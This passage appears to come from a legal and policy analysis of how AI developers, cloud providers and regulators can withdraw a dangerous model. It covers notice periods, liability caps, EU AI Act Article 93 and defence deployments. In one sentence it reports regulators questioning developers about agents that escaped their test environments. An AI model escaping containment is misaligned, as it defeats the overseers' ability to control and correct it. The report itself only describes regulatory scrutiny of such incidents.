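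This arrangement has a safety advantage because the developer can write its suspension rights into its own contract with the end customer, and the cloud company can point to them if the customer complains. The 2024 terms are more than two years old, and Anthropic may well have replaced them, so today's customers should check whether they have accepted terms from Anthropic as well as Google, and what those terms allow.

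### Does the developer's safety exception reach the cloud's customer?

OpenAI's safety exception applies to the promise it made to its own API customers, and usually does not extend to customers who use its models through a cloud provider. A bank that uses GPT-5 on Azure, for example, got its promise from Microsoft. To remove the model early, Microsoft has to rely on its own emergency clause, which mentions compliance and security but not safety.

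A cloud company can solve this by adopting the developer's exception, as AWS has done once. GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock follows the lifecycle terms that OpenAI applies to the same model on its own platform. AWS says these terms include the notice period and the "exceptions for safety or compliance". Bedrock sets no separate minimum availability date for the model. If OpenAI shortened the notice for safety reasons, AWS could do the same without breaking its promise to customers, so it would lose its strongest reason to delay.

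If AWS has adopted whichever version of OpenAI's policy is current, Bedrock customers lose rights whenever OpenAI weakens that policy, as it did between August and November 2026. AWS also does not say who decides whether safety requires a faster timeline. OpenAI is the natural choice because it has the test results, but AWS could reasonably insist on seeing them.

AWS may have agreed to this because OpenAI insisted on it, or because it was simpler than negotiating separate dates. Either way, because AWS spelled out a safety exception for GPT-6.1 Sol, it is harder to read one into its promises about other models. A customer's lawyer would argue that AWS knew how to include one and left it out elsewhere.

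The same solution would not currently work for Claude, because Anthropic's retirement policy has no safety exception for AWS to adopt. If AWS applied that policy to a Claude model on Bedrock, customers would get less notice of routine retirements, but AWS would have no clearer right to remove the model in an emergency.

Anthropic and Microsoft both publish retirement rules for Claude on Foundry. Anthropic runs the model there and applies its own retirement dates. Microsoft says its lifecycle policy also covers partners' models, although notification times can differ. In June 2026 Microsoft listed every Claude model on Foundry as a preview, which would entitle customers to only 30 days' notice under its policy. Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice is probably the better guide for a publicly released model, since Anthropic is the seller, but in an emergency each company could cite the policy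 that suited it.

### One model, several end dates

These separate policies give the same model very different end dates. The table compares the end dates for one Claude model and two GPT models with those on the developers' own APIs. Microsoft's dates come from its June 2026 schedule and may have changed since.

| Model and route | Removal date | Gap from the developer's API |
| --- | --- | --- |
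| Claude Sonnet 4.5: Claude API and Claude Platform on AWS | 30 Nov 2026 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: Foundry, by Anthropic's dates | 30 Nov 2026 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: Foundry, by Microsoft's June schedule | 19 Oct 2026 | 42 days earlier |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: Bedrock | 8 Apr 2027 | 129 days later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: Google Cloud | No date in the September 2026 guide | Unknown |
| GPT-5: OpenAI API | 11 Dec 2026 | None |
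| GPT-5: Azure | 6 Feb 2027 | 57 days later |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 snapshot: OpenAI API | 14 Jan 2027 | None |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 snapshot: Azure | 1 Oct 2026 | 105 days earlier |

Microsoft probably hasn't updated its date for Sonnet 4.5 yet, because Anthropic announced the model's retirement only on 30 September. The gap on Bedrock is real and mostly due to AWS's longer notice. Anthropic and AWS announced the retirement of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day in April 2026, but Anthropic removed it after 62 days and AWS after 183.

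Microsoft can retire a GPT model on Azure before or after OpenAI does. Microsoft sets the retirement date by counting months from the model's launch, while OpenAI decides later when to announce a shutdown. Azure customers therefore lost one model more than three months before OpenAI's own customers were due to, and will keep another model two months longer than OpenAI's customers will, if Microsoft has kept to its June schedule.

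Because of these gaps, a cloud company may be selling a model that its developer has stopped running. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on its own platforms on 5 August 2026, but AWS will sell it until 8 January 2027, 156 days later. In September, Google Cloud's guide still listed Opus 4.1, as well as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had retired in June, though the guide may have been out of date. If somebody discovered a danger in Opus 4.1 this December, Anthropic would already have retired it on its own platforms, and AWS and perhaps Google would have to decide whether to switch it off on theirs.

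The companies' labels are also confusing because the same word can mean different things. A Legacy model on Bedrock has an end date and is closed to new customers, while a Legacy model on Foundry is still open to them. Microsoft's documentation uses "Deprecated" for a model that still works, but in its software interface the word means that the model has stopped working. A software firm that monitors its models across three clouds could easily misread one of these labels.

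The final table sets out the notice, exceptions and decision-maker for each set of published terms.

| Terms | Normal notice | Published exception | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Foundry and Azure OpenAI (May 2026) | 60 days, or 30 for previews | Compliance or security issues; shortened notice | Microsoft |
| Bedrock, models launched before 7 September 2026 | Six months | None in the lifecycle policy | The developer starts the period; AWS sets its minimum length |
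| Bedrock, models launched since then | Six months or 45 days, as stated on the model card | None that applies to all models | AWS publishes the dates; the developer's role is unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock | OpenAI's notice period | Safety or compliance | Probably OpenAI, with AWS carrying out the removal |
| Gemini models on Google Cloud (May 2026) | No stated minimum | None in the lifecycle policy | Google |
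| Google Cloud services in general | 12 months, according to ConductAtlas | Anything not yet generally available | Google |
| Claude on Vertex AI (March 2024) | 30 days to end the agreement; reasonable efforts to give notice of a suspension | Risk to the Services, violation, illegality, higher cost, loss of a vendor's service | Anthropic, acting through Google |

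## What a sudden withdrawal costs the developer

When a developer withdraws a model overnight, some customers will already have paid for capacity they can no longer use, and others will want compensation for work they couldn't do. Under the public contracts, the developer in the test case would probably owe the bank only a small part of its loss. Large customers often negotiate their own terms, most of which are unpublished, so the bank might be better protected than it would be under the public contracts. The developer stands to lose more from customers who leave.

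### Capacity bought in advance

Some of the reserved capacity OpenAI sells is tied to a single model. Under OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, a customer buys units of capacity on one model snapshot for at least 30 days. In July 2026, a unit for GPT-5.5 cost $750 a day and covered 50,000 tokens a minute. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* lets a customer reserve a set dollar amount of usage per minute on one model. Reserving $2 a minute costs $2,880 a day, or about $1.05 million a year. If OpenAI withdrew the model, the customer would be paying for capacity it couldn't use unless OpenAI agreed to move the reservation to another model.

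Other commitments are more flexible. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Guaranteed Capacity, under which large customers commit to annual spending for one, two or three years. They can spend the money on any of OpenAI's products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will now let your company pay to ensure 'guaranteed capacity'*, and Quartz (2026) reports that longer commitments earn bigger discounts. If OpenAI suddenly withdrew one model, these customers could spend the money on another, so OpenAI would have no obvious refund to pay. A customer with two years left and no use for the remaining models could still be held to the commitment, because minimum commitments under OpenAI's standard agreement are non-cancellable unless the law or the agreement provides otherwise (clause 6.1).

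Anthropic used to sell reserved capacity called Priority Tier, which committed a customer to one model version for one to twelve months. According to Anthropic's *Service tiers*, as of November 2026 it honours existing commitments but sells no new ones, and it doesn't offer Priority Tier on its newest models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Customers who prepay for ordinary use hold credits that are non-refundable and expire after a year under Anthropic's *Credit Terms*. They can presumably spend these on another Claude model, but the one-year limit keeps running during a suspension.

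The cloud companies sell reserved capacity too. AWS's *Service tiers for optimizing performance and cost* recommends Bedrock's Reserved tier for applications that "cannot tolerate any downtime". Customers would surely cite that phrase to AWS after a withdrawal. Those who bought capacity from a cloud company would complain to that company first, but the developer might then have to reimburse it.

### What an uptime promise is worth

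Providers usually measure uptime by the month. A promise of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. If the model is off for 18 of those days, uptime falls to 40%, far below any normal target.

OpenAI promises 99.9% uptime on Scale Tier. Anthropic only "targets" 99.5% on Priority Tier, which allows about three and a half hours of downtime a month. Its advertised target was still 99.9% in August 2025. Customers without reserved capacity get weaker commitments. Anthropic serves its standard tier on a best-effort basis. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Is there an SLA for latency guarantees on the various engines?* still said "We will be publishing SLAs".

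Some of the most capable models have the weakest service guarantees. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, which covers a premium service for faster answers, guarantees speed for some older models but not for GPT-6 Astra. Given this and the end of Priority Tier, a developer may have made few service promises about the model it is most likely to need to withdraw.

The size of OpenAI's credits seems to depend on the customer's contract, since the FAQ says only that "eligible Enterprise agreements" may provide them when OpenAI misses its speed targets. For Azure, the software-purchasing consultancy Redress Compliance describes a credit when uptime falls below 99.9% and a different credit structure for reserved capacity. Providers typically calculate credits as a share of the monthly bill, so even a generous credit is a poor measure of the customer's loss.

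A deliberate withdrawal may not count as downtime under a service level agreement. These agreements commonly exclude suspensions that the main contract allows. Many also count only failures of the provider's servers, whereas a request for a removed model typically gets the same error as a misspelled model name. The bank would call this absurd, because it paid for that model and cannot use it. The developer would reply that its service was working and that the rest of the contract governs the removal of a model.

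Redress Compliance reports that Azure's credits also exclude outages of the content filter. If Microsoft kept the model running behind a hastily built safety filter and the filter failed, customers might get no credit for the interruption. Redress adds that most credit claims fail because customers haven't collected the data to prove them, though a publicly announced withdrawal would be easy to prove.

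### The limits on liability

If the withdrawal breached the contract, the bank could claim damages (compensation for its loss). Both developers limit damages by excluding certain kinds of loss and capping the total.

Anthropic caps its liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months (L.3). It also excludes indirect losses, which it says include lost profits, lost business and the cost of buying a substitute. The last exclusion is important in a withdrawal because a sensible customer would first buy a substitute. The only exception to these limits is Anthropic's promise to defend customers against intellectual property claims. If the withdrawal is a suspension on a listed ground, Anthropic owes nothing.

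OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has a similar cap, equal to what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event (14.2). The agreement also excludes indirect losses and lost profits (14.1) but doesn't mention the cost of a substitute, so a customer has a better chance of recovering that cost. Neither limit applies to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The cap was still in the terms ConductAtlas captured in 2026, and ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* shows that OpenAI still makes exceptions to it.

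Preview customers have almost no protection. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services (12.3), and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap its liability for such services at $1,000 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever is less.

### Is a deliberate withdrawal wilful misconduct?

A developer withdraws a model on purpose, knowing that customers will suffer. If that amounts to wilful misconduct, OpenAI loses both the liability cap and the exclusion of lost profits. The bank would argue that OpenAI knew it had promised ten more months of service, chose to break that promise and could foresee the damage.

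OpenAI has the better argument if it withdraws a model in good faith. Companies often break contracts deliberately, for instance because performing them has become too expensive, and the agreement calls this "breach". If every deliberate breach were also "misconduct", the liability cap would protect OpenAI mainly against accidents. "Misconduct" suggests something worse, such as dishonesty or an intention to harm, and a developer that gives up revenue to protect the public is unlikely to be guilty of either.

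The answer would change if safety were a pretext. Suppose OpenAI exaggerated a test result to avoid giving six months' notice because it wanted the model's servers for a more profitable product. The bank could then allege deception as well as breach of contract. A developer that expects a dispute should therefore keep the test results and a record of who made each decision and when.

Gross negligence usually means an extreme lack of care. The withdrawal itself would rarely qualify, unless the developer carelessly switched off the wrong model or gave no warning when it could easily have given a day's notice. The bank's lawyers could more plausibly argue that the release was grossly negligent, because the developer sold the model for eight months without testing it properly and this led to the sudden withdrawal. Announcing that the model is dangerous helps them make this argument, so the developer's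 own lawyers have reason to worry about the announcement. But missing a capability despite serious testing is not gross negligence, because capabilities can be hard to find.

Anthropic's liability limits make no exception for wilful misconduct, but they apply only as far as the law permits. Both companies' contracts with American customers choose California law, which restricts clauses that excuse fraud or wilful injury but generally lets businesses limit what they owe for an ordinary breach. An American customer of Anthropic would probably need to show deception or some other wrong beyond the breach itself to avoid the limits. Irish law governs the contracts of customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, so the result could differ.

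### The bank loses the model for 18 days

Suppose the bank buys directly from the developer and has paid it $12 million over the past year, partly for an earlier model. The 24 units it now reserves cost $18,000 a day at OpenAI's July price for GPT-5.5, or about $6.6 million a year. Its order form commits it to the reservation and to $12 million of spending for the full year. To compare the contracts, assume it has negotiated an identical reservation with Anthropic and otherwise accepted the public terms.

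When the model is withdrawn, the bank spends $2 million on temporary staff to read loan documents and on engineers to move its software. It also loses $6 million in profit on loans it makes late or not at all, for a total loss of $8 million. These figures are invented. Over the 18 days, the bank also pays $324,000 for capacity it can't use. This isn't an additional loss, because the bank would have paid it anyway, but a refund would offset part of the $8 million.

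Assume too that the bank negotiated a credit with OpenAI worth 25% of the month's reservation fee whenever uptime falls well below the target. The fee for 30 days is $540,000, so the credit is $135,000. (If the 18 days straddled two months, the bank could claim a credit for each and get twice as much.)

| Contract and outcome | Credit | Refund or damages | Cap | Loss left with the bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
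| Anthropic: suspension on a listed ground | None | None | Not reached | $8 million |
| Anthropic: breach of contract | None | $324,000 | $12 million | About $7.7 million |
| OpenAI: suspension that the contract allows | $135,000 at most | None | Not reached | About $7.9 million |
| OpenAI: ordinary breach | Counted towards damages | Up to $2 million | $12 million | At least $6 million |
| OpenAI: wilful misconduct | Counted towards damages | Up to $8 million | None | Possibly nothing |

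If Anthropic breached the contract, the contract's exclusions would prevent the bank from recovering its lost profits and probably most of the $2 million, since temporary staff are a substitute for the model. The bank could then argue only for the value of the capacity it had paid for and not received. If OpenAI breached its agreement, the bank could claim the $2 million as a direct loss, though OpenAI would argue that some of it was "incidental", which the agreement also excludes.

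The $12 million cap does not affect any of these outcomes, because the exclusions account for nearly all of the reduction in what the customer can recover. The cap matters more to a small customer that depends heavily on the model. A software firm that pays $50,000 a year and has to refund $400,000 to its own clients could recover at most $50,000, even if an arbitrator accepted the whole $400,000 as a direct loss.

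The bank might also reduce its payments without suing. OpenAI's *API Platform*, a help page on Scale Tier, says that units renew daily after the first invoice period and that customers can cancel them in their account settings. A bank without a year-long commitment could stop paying fairly quickly for reserved capacity it can no longer use.

### How long customers take to move

There is little good evidence on how long it takes to switch models. OpenAI advises Fast mode customers to spread a move between snapshots "over the course of a few hours". That is a reasonable estimate for redirecting requests once everything is ready, but it excludes the time needed to choose a new model, rewrite instructions and check the results. A bank may need weeks for the checking alone, particularly if its risk department must approve the replacement.

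Customers would also slow each other down. When OpenAI's Fast mode is already performing poorly and a customer's traffic rises too quickly, OpenAI may move some of that customer's requests to slower standard processing. Both conditions are likely on the day of an emergency withdrawal, when thousands of customers switch to the same replacement. Even more customers could be switching on a cloud platform, since Anthropic counted more than 100,000 running Claude on Bedrock in April 2026.

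The notice periods in deprecation policies are only a rough guide to how long it takes to switch models, because they also depend on the developer's own costs. Customers may need less time than they are given, or may put the work off until the last week.

There is little evidence on losses either. Redress Compliance's *The SLA Gap in Enterprise AI Contracts* describes a global financial firm that used an AI model to process documents and had no service level agreement. A four-hour outage had a "measurable downstream impact" on its work for clients. Redress doesn't name the firm or put a figure on the damage, and it earns money by negotiating better contracts, so it has an interest in presenting alarming cases.

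An 18-day withdrawal lasts 108 times as long as that outage, but the loss would not necessarily be 108 times as large. It could be smaller because the firm would bring in staff or another model after a day or two, or larger because clients would not wait 18 days, whereas the firm could catch up on four hours of delayed documents in an evening. After the outage, Redress negotiated a service level amendment for the firm. A large customer can sometimes get a concession that its original contract didn't require, because the provider wants to keep its business.

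### Lawsuits against lost sales

Legal claims would probably not deter a large developer from withdrawing a model it believed to be dangerous. Customers of both companies give up the right to bring class actions, so each customer has to decide whether its own claim is worth pursuing. Under OpenAI's agreement, the party that starts an arbitration pays the filing fees. If 25 or more customers with the same lawyers bring similar claims, an arbitrator hears them in batches of up to 50, which lowers costs for both sides. Most small customers would give up long before their claims reached an arbitrator.

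The lost revenue could be much larger. Outlook Business reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, or about $1.5 billion over 18 days. If the withdrawn model brought in a third of this, and half of that spending moved to other Claude models, Anthropic would lose about $250 million. Its revenue has grown quickly since April, so the same assumptions would now give a higher figure.

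Many of the developer's costs would continue after a withdrawal, including committed cloud spending. Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026), citing The Information, put Anthropic's commitment to Google at $200 billion over five years, or about $110 million a day. Anthropic's IPO filing, which is more reliable, gives a much lower minimum, perhaps because the press figure includes optional spending. A developer that is short of capacity could use the withdrawn model's machines to serve its other models and might recover much of the lost revenue, though not from customers who had left.

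Losing business from those customers is the more lasting worry. If the bank responds by giving half its business to a competitor, the developer loses $6 million a year, three times what it might owe for an ordinary breach under OpenAI's contract. The bank can do this even if the withdrawal was entirely lawful, and no liability clause can prevent it. Even where the fee is non-refundable under the contract, offering the bank its $324,000 back would cost far less than losing that business.

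A developer's managers might still hesitate, because lost sales are certain and the danger may never materialise. But keeping the model on sale also carries a legal risk. The contract's liability limits bind only the customers who accepted it, so a stranger injured by someone's misuse of the model could still sue. That person's lawyers could use evidence that the developer had seen the test results and kept selling.

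## Laws that compel a withdrawal and laws that require notice

So far the developer in the test case has withdrawn its model by choice, so the bank can complain that the developer chose to break a promise. That complaint is much weaker if a government ordered the withdrawal. The European Commission has had the power to take a model off the EU market since 2 August 2026, but as of late November it had only asked developers questions. Other European laws help the customer by requiring notice or time to move, and they make little or no explicit allowance for dangerous models.

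### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

The EU AI Act gives the Commission direct authority over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and the Commission's AI Office handles the daily work. The strictest duties fall on developers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale damage. The model in the test case would almost certainly qualify as one of these.

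Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*, July 2026 text). In EU product law, withdrawing a product stops further supply, while recalling it also covers copies that buyers already have. The difference is small for a model that customers use over the internet, because every answer is a new act of supply, but it matters more for a copy on someone else's machines.

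The full route has five steps:

1. The AI Office asks the developer for documents and information (Article 91).
2. It evaluates the model itself if the answers are insufficient or it wants to investigate a systemic risk (Article 92).
3. It may hold a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.
4. The Commission requests a measure under Article 93, such as withdrawal.
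5. If the developer intentionally or negligently fails to comply, the Commission can fine it (Article 101).

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), when the European Commission evaluates a model, it can demand access to the weights, the source code and the servers, up to everything the developer's own employees can reach. It can also make the developer switch off any logs that would show what the evaluators are doing. But the AI Office has to consult a board of member states' representatives before it evaluates a model, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, and good tests take time to run.

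The Commission probably doesn't have to take every step before requesting a withdrawal. Article 93 requires a prior evaluation only for measures that reduce a systemic risk while the model stays on sale. For a withdrawal, it requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate", and the dialogue is optional. A developer would surely argue that the Commission can't know whether a withdrawal is necessary without testing the model. In practice, an evaluation is therefore likely unless the developer's own results already prove the danger.

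Although Article 93 uses the word "request", the developer isn't free to refuse. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than the $8 million the bank lost in the worked example. The fine would take time, because the Commission must first give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

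Developers also have a right to be heard before the Commission takes a measure. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives them the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation (2019/1020). Under that article, developers normally get at least 10 working days to respond, but an authority can act first and hear them afterwards if the decision is urgent for reasons of health, safety or another public interest.

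### Urgent orders

The implementing regulation, which took effect on 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, also offers a faster route. Article 5(3) lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act, which means that the evidence points that way at first sight, without a full investigation.

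In the test case, the first condition is easy to meet, but the second is harder because crossing a danger threshold isn't in itself an infringement. Article 55 of the Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a developer that kept selling the model without adequate safeguards would probably be infringing it. A developer trying to remove the model would be doing roughly what the article requires. The Commission's grounds for an urgent order are therefore strongest when the developer resists withdrawal, and weak when the developer would welcome the order.

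A developer might also challenge Article 5(3) in court. It could point out that the AI Act refers to requesting measures, and that the Commission adopted the regulation under provisions about the detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. The Commission could answer that an interim order is only an urgent form of the power in Article 93. Most developers would probably obey the order while challenging it.

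### How far the Commission has gone

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety and the monitoring of models already on the market. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

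On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from their test environments. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the first step is always a request for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging EU leaders to ensure that the Commission follows these requests with evaluations and, where needed, removal from the market and fines.

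The November questions came ten weeks after the first requests, and both came at the first step. We can infer little from this about how fast the Commission would act if a developer sent it clear evidence of an imminent danger. But a regulator that learns about incidents from newspapers is unlikely to order a withdrawal before the developer has decided on one.

### What the Code of Practice asks of its signatories

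The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closer than the developers' own safety frameworks to a duty to withdraw. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories will go on making a model available only if its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the signatory must do three things before it proceeds:

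- restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary";
- add safety or security measures;
- assess the risks again.

Measure 4.2 fits the test case well because it covers models already on sale and doesn't depend on misuse by a customer. The developer must also allow a safety margin in case earlier tests failed to bring out what the model can do, as happened here. The words "as necessary" let the developer rely on a filter that works, but if no filter works, the developer probably could not keep selling the model in the EU and still honour the Code.

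The AI Office would also be told about the problem. When new evidence materially undermines the case that a model's risks are acceptable, a signatory must update its report on the model within "a reasonable amount of time", then give the AI Office the update within five business days. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, might let the company wait until its next regular Risk Report to include the new evidence.

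The Code is voluntary. By July 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed it, X had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had not signed, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. But a developer that signed the Code and then ignored Measure 4.2 would struggle to convince the Commission that it was mitigating the risk in some other way.

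Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the Code as developers of their own models. The Code recognises the importance of cooperating with licensees, but Measure 4.2 doesn't require Microsoft to stop serving a model that OpenAI has found dangerous. Article 93 likewise refers to the model's provider, which normally means the developer. If the Commission asked OpenAI to withdraw a model, OpenAI would still have to get Microsoft to switch off the Azure version, though it could show Microsoft the Commission's request.

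### California and New York

American state laws on frontier models, the most capable ones, rely mainly on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Act does not give any official the power to take a model off the market.

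California law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer promised in its framework to withdraw any model that crossed a certain threshold, the state could penalise it for breaking that promise. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain no such clear promise, and this rule gives their lawyers a reason to continue leaving it out. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

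New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That might have covered a model already on sale, depending on what "deploy" means, a question that also arises under OpenAI's framework. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's and seem to have removed the ban. Soares reported in July that federal lawmakers were proposing a kill switch that would let developers suspend or shut down their models in response to severe risks.

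### Laws that give customers time

If the bank is in the EU, its strongest protection is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, Regulation 2022/2554), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025. DORA is meant to keep banks working when a technology supplier fails or leaves. It covers digital services supplied on a continuing basis, which should include access to a model. The main duties apply when the service supports a "critical or important" function, and a bank's lending probably counts.

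Article 28(8) of DORA requires the bank to have a tested plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business. Article 30 requires the contract to include minimum notice periods for termination and a "mandatory adequate transition period" during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves. DORA doesn't set the number of days, and it makes no exception for a service that turns out to be dangerous.

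A developer that had agreed to such a transition period and withdrew the model immediately would probably breach the contract. It could argue that a suspension isn't an exit, so the transition period hasn't started. It could also offer a weaker model as a substitute, which would be a better defence if the contract described the service as access to the developer's models than if it named the snapshot. The bank could also face questions from its own regulator, because DORA requires the bank, not the developer, to have a working exit plan.

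Article 30 also requires the supplier to tell the bank about any development that might materially affect its ability to provide the service. A developer with alarming test results may therefore have to warn the bank before deciding what to do. Hundreds of financial firms might then learn that something was wrong with a model that anybody could still use. The developer could limit the risk by warning of a possible interruption without describing the dangerous capability.

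The EU Data Act (Regulation 2023/2854) protects customers who decide to switch cloud providers, but it doesn't oblige a developer to keep a model on sale for customers who want to stay. Under Article 25, a provider can demand at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. The provider must then complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible, and must keep the service running meanwhile. It is uncertain whether access to a model is a "data processing service" of the kind these rules cover.

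Under Article 13 of the Data Act, a term that one business imposes on another is presumed unfair if it lets the first business end the contract at unreasonably short notice. There is an exception for "serious grounds", and the risk that a model could help to kill people is surely one. But Article 13 covers terms about data access and use, so it may not apply to the bank's contract. The Commission proposed changes to the Data Act in November 2025, so customers should check the current text.

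Consumer law protects people who pay for a chatbot at home, but not the bank or the insurer's clerk who uses the model at work. Under Article 19 of the EU's Digital Content Directive (2019/770), a trader can change a continuing digital service only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it. If the change harms the consumer's use in more than a minor way, the trader must give notice "reasonably in advance", and the consumer normally has 30 days to end the contract free of charge. If its consumer terms mention safety as a reason for changes, a developer would have a good case that an hour's notice is reasonable in an emergency.

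The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 sets no fixed notice period either. Schedule 2 lists terms that may be unfair, including one that lets a trader end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice "except where there are serious grounds". Removing one model from a subscription that still includes several others may not end the contract, so the consumer might have to complain about a change to the service instead.

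| Law | Protects | Period | Safety exception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DORA, Articles 28 and 30 | EU financial firms | "Adequate" transition period and agreed notice | None |
| Data Act, Article 25 | Cloud customers who are switching | Up to 2 months' notice, then 30 days or at most 7 months | None for the duty to maintain service |
| Data Act, Article 13 | Businesses with imposed terms about data | No unreasonably short notice | "Serious grounds" |
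| Digital Content Directive, Article 19 | EU consumers | Reasonable advance notice; 30 days to leave | None, but safety can be a valid reason |
| Consumer Rights Act, Schedule 2 | UK consumers | Reasonable notice | "Serious grounds" |

### Why an order changes the contractual position

A company that stops performing a contract because the government told it to is in a much better position than one that stops by choice. Contracts usually deal with this in up to three clauses. An illegality clause lets a party stop when continuing would break the law, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms both include one. A change-of-law clause covers new rules that make performance illegal or more expensive, and often leads to renegotiation or exit. A force majeure clause, such as clause 16.9 of OpenAI's agreement, covers events outside a party's control, typically war, natural disaster and government action.

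General contract law also helps a developer that is legally required to withdraw a model. Section 1511 of the California Civil Code excuses a party when the "operation of law" prevents it from performing, even if the contract says otherwise. Irish law, which governs the two developers' contracts with European customers, generally releases a party when a later legal change makes performance illegal. The US export control that led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 was clearly government action, so Anthropic didn't have to argue about what counts as a "risk to the Services".

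Usually none of this applies to a voluntary withdrawal, because the developer chose to stop. That holds even when a test reveals an unexpected capability, since the model already had that capability when the developer sold it.

| Reason for the withdrawal | Illegality | Change of law | Force majeure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding government order | Applies | Only if a new rule lies behind it | Usually applies, unless the developer was at fault |
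| Request under Article 93 | Probably applies in the EU | Doubtful | Probably applies, with the same limit |
| Duty to mitigate under Article 55, no order | Arguable in the EU | Doubtful | Weak |
| Developer's own judgment | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Usually doesn't apply |

The third row may be the most useful to the developer. The test case's assumption that no law forbids the model is doubtful in Europe once the developer has seen the results. If its filters have failed and nothing else reduces the risk enough, the developer can argue that Article 55 requires it to stop serving the model even though the Commission hasn't asked it to. The bank would reply that Article 55 requires only mitigation, so the developer would need evidence, as under OpenAI's suspension clause, that no narrower measure would have worked. A change-of-law clause is less promising because the duty was already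 in force when the bank signed.

An order doesn't always excuse the developer. An interim measure under Article 5(3) requires a prima facie infringement, so the order the developer relies on as an excuse also suggests that it did something wrong. The bank could argue that the developer brought the order on itself by releasing the model without adequate tests, and courts are reluctant to excuse a party for an event it caused. The order also covers only the EU, so a bank in New York could fairly say that it didn't make serving a customer there illegal.

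A developer might try to turn its own decision into a legal duty. It could offer the AI Office a commitment under Article 93(3) to keep the model off the EU market until it had better safeguards. If the Commission made the commitment binding, serving the model there would break the law. The bank would argue, with some justification, that the developer had brought the order on itself, although the Commission would have reviewed the danger independently before agreeing. The commitment would also not cover the time before the Commission's decision, so a developer that had switched the model off three weeks earlier would still have to justify those three weeks under its contracts.

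## Government and defence contracts

A government can be an AI developer's customer as well as its regulator. In the test case, the developer can't reach the defence agency's isolated network, so even if the contract allows withdrawal, the developer must persuade the agency to switch the model off. The agency could reasonably refuse if its staff were relying on the model during an operation.

The best evidence on this problem comes from a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The Department said it could not depend on a model that its supplier might disable. Anthropic answered that it had no way to disable the model. That answer helped Anthropic in court, but it also means Anthropic could not remove a dangerous model from the Pentagon's systems by itself.

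### How Claude runs on defence systems

Anthropic sued the Department twice, under two different laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of the cases on 27 August, describes how the Department runs Claude. Since March 2025, the Department has used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Once Anthropic hands the model to the Department or a main contractor, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what the Department's staff ask it.

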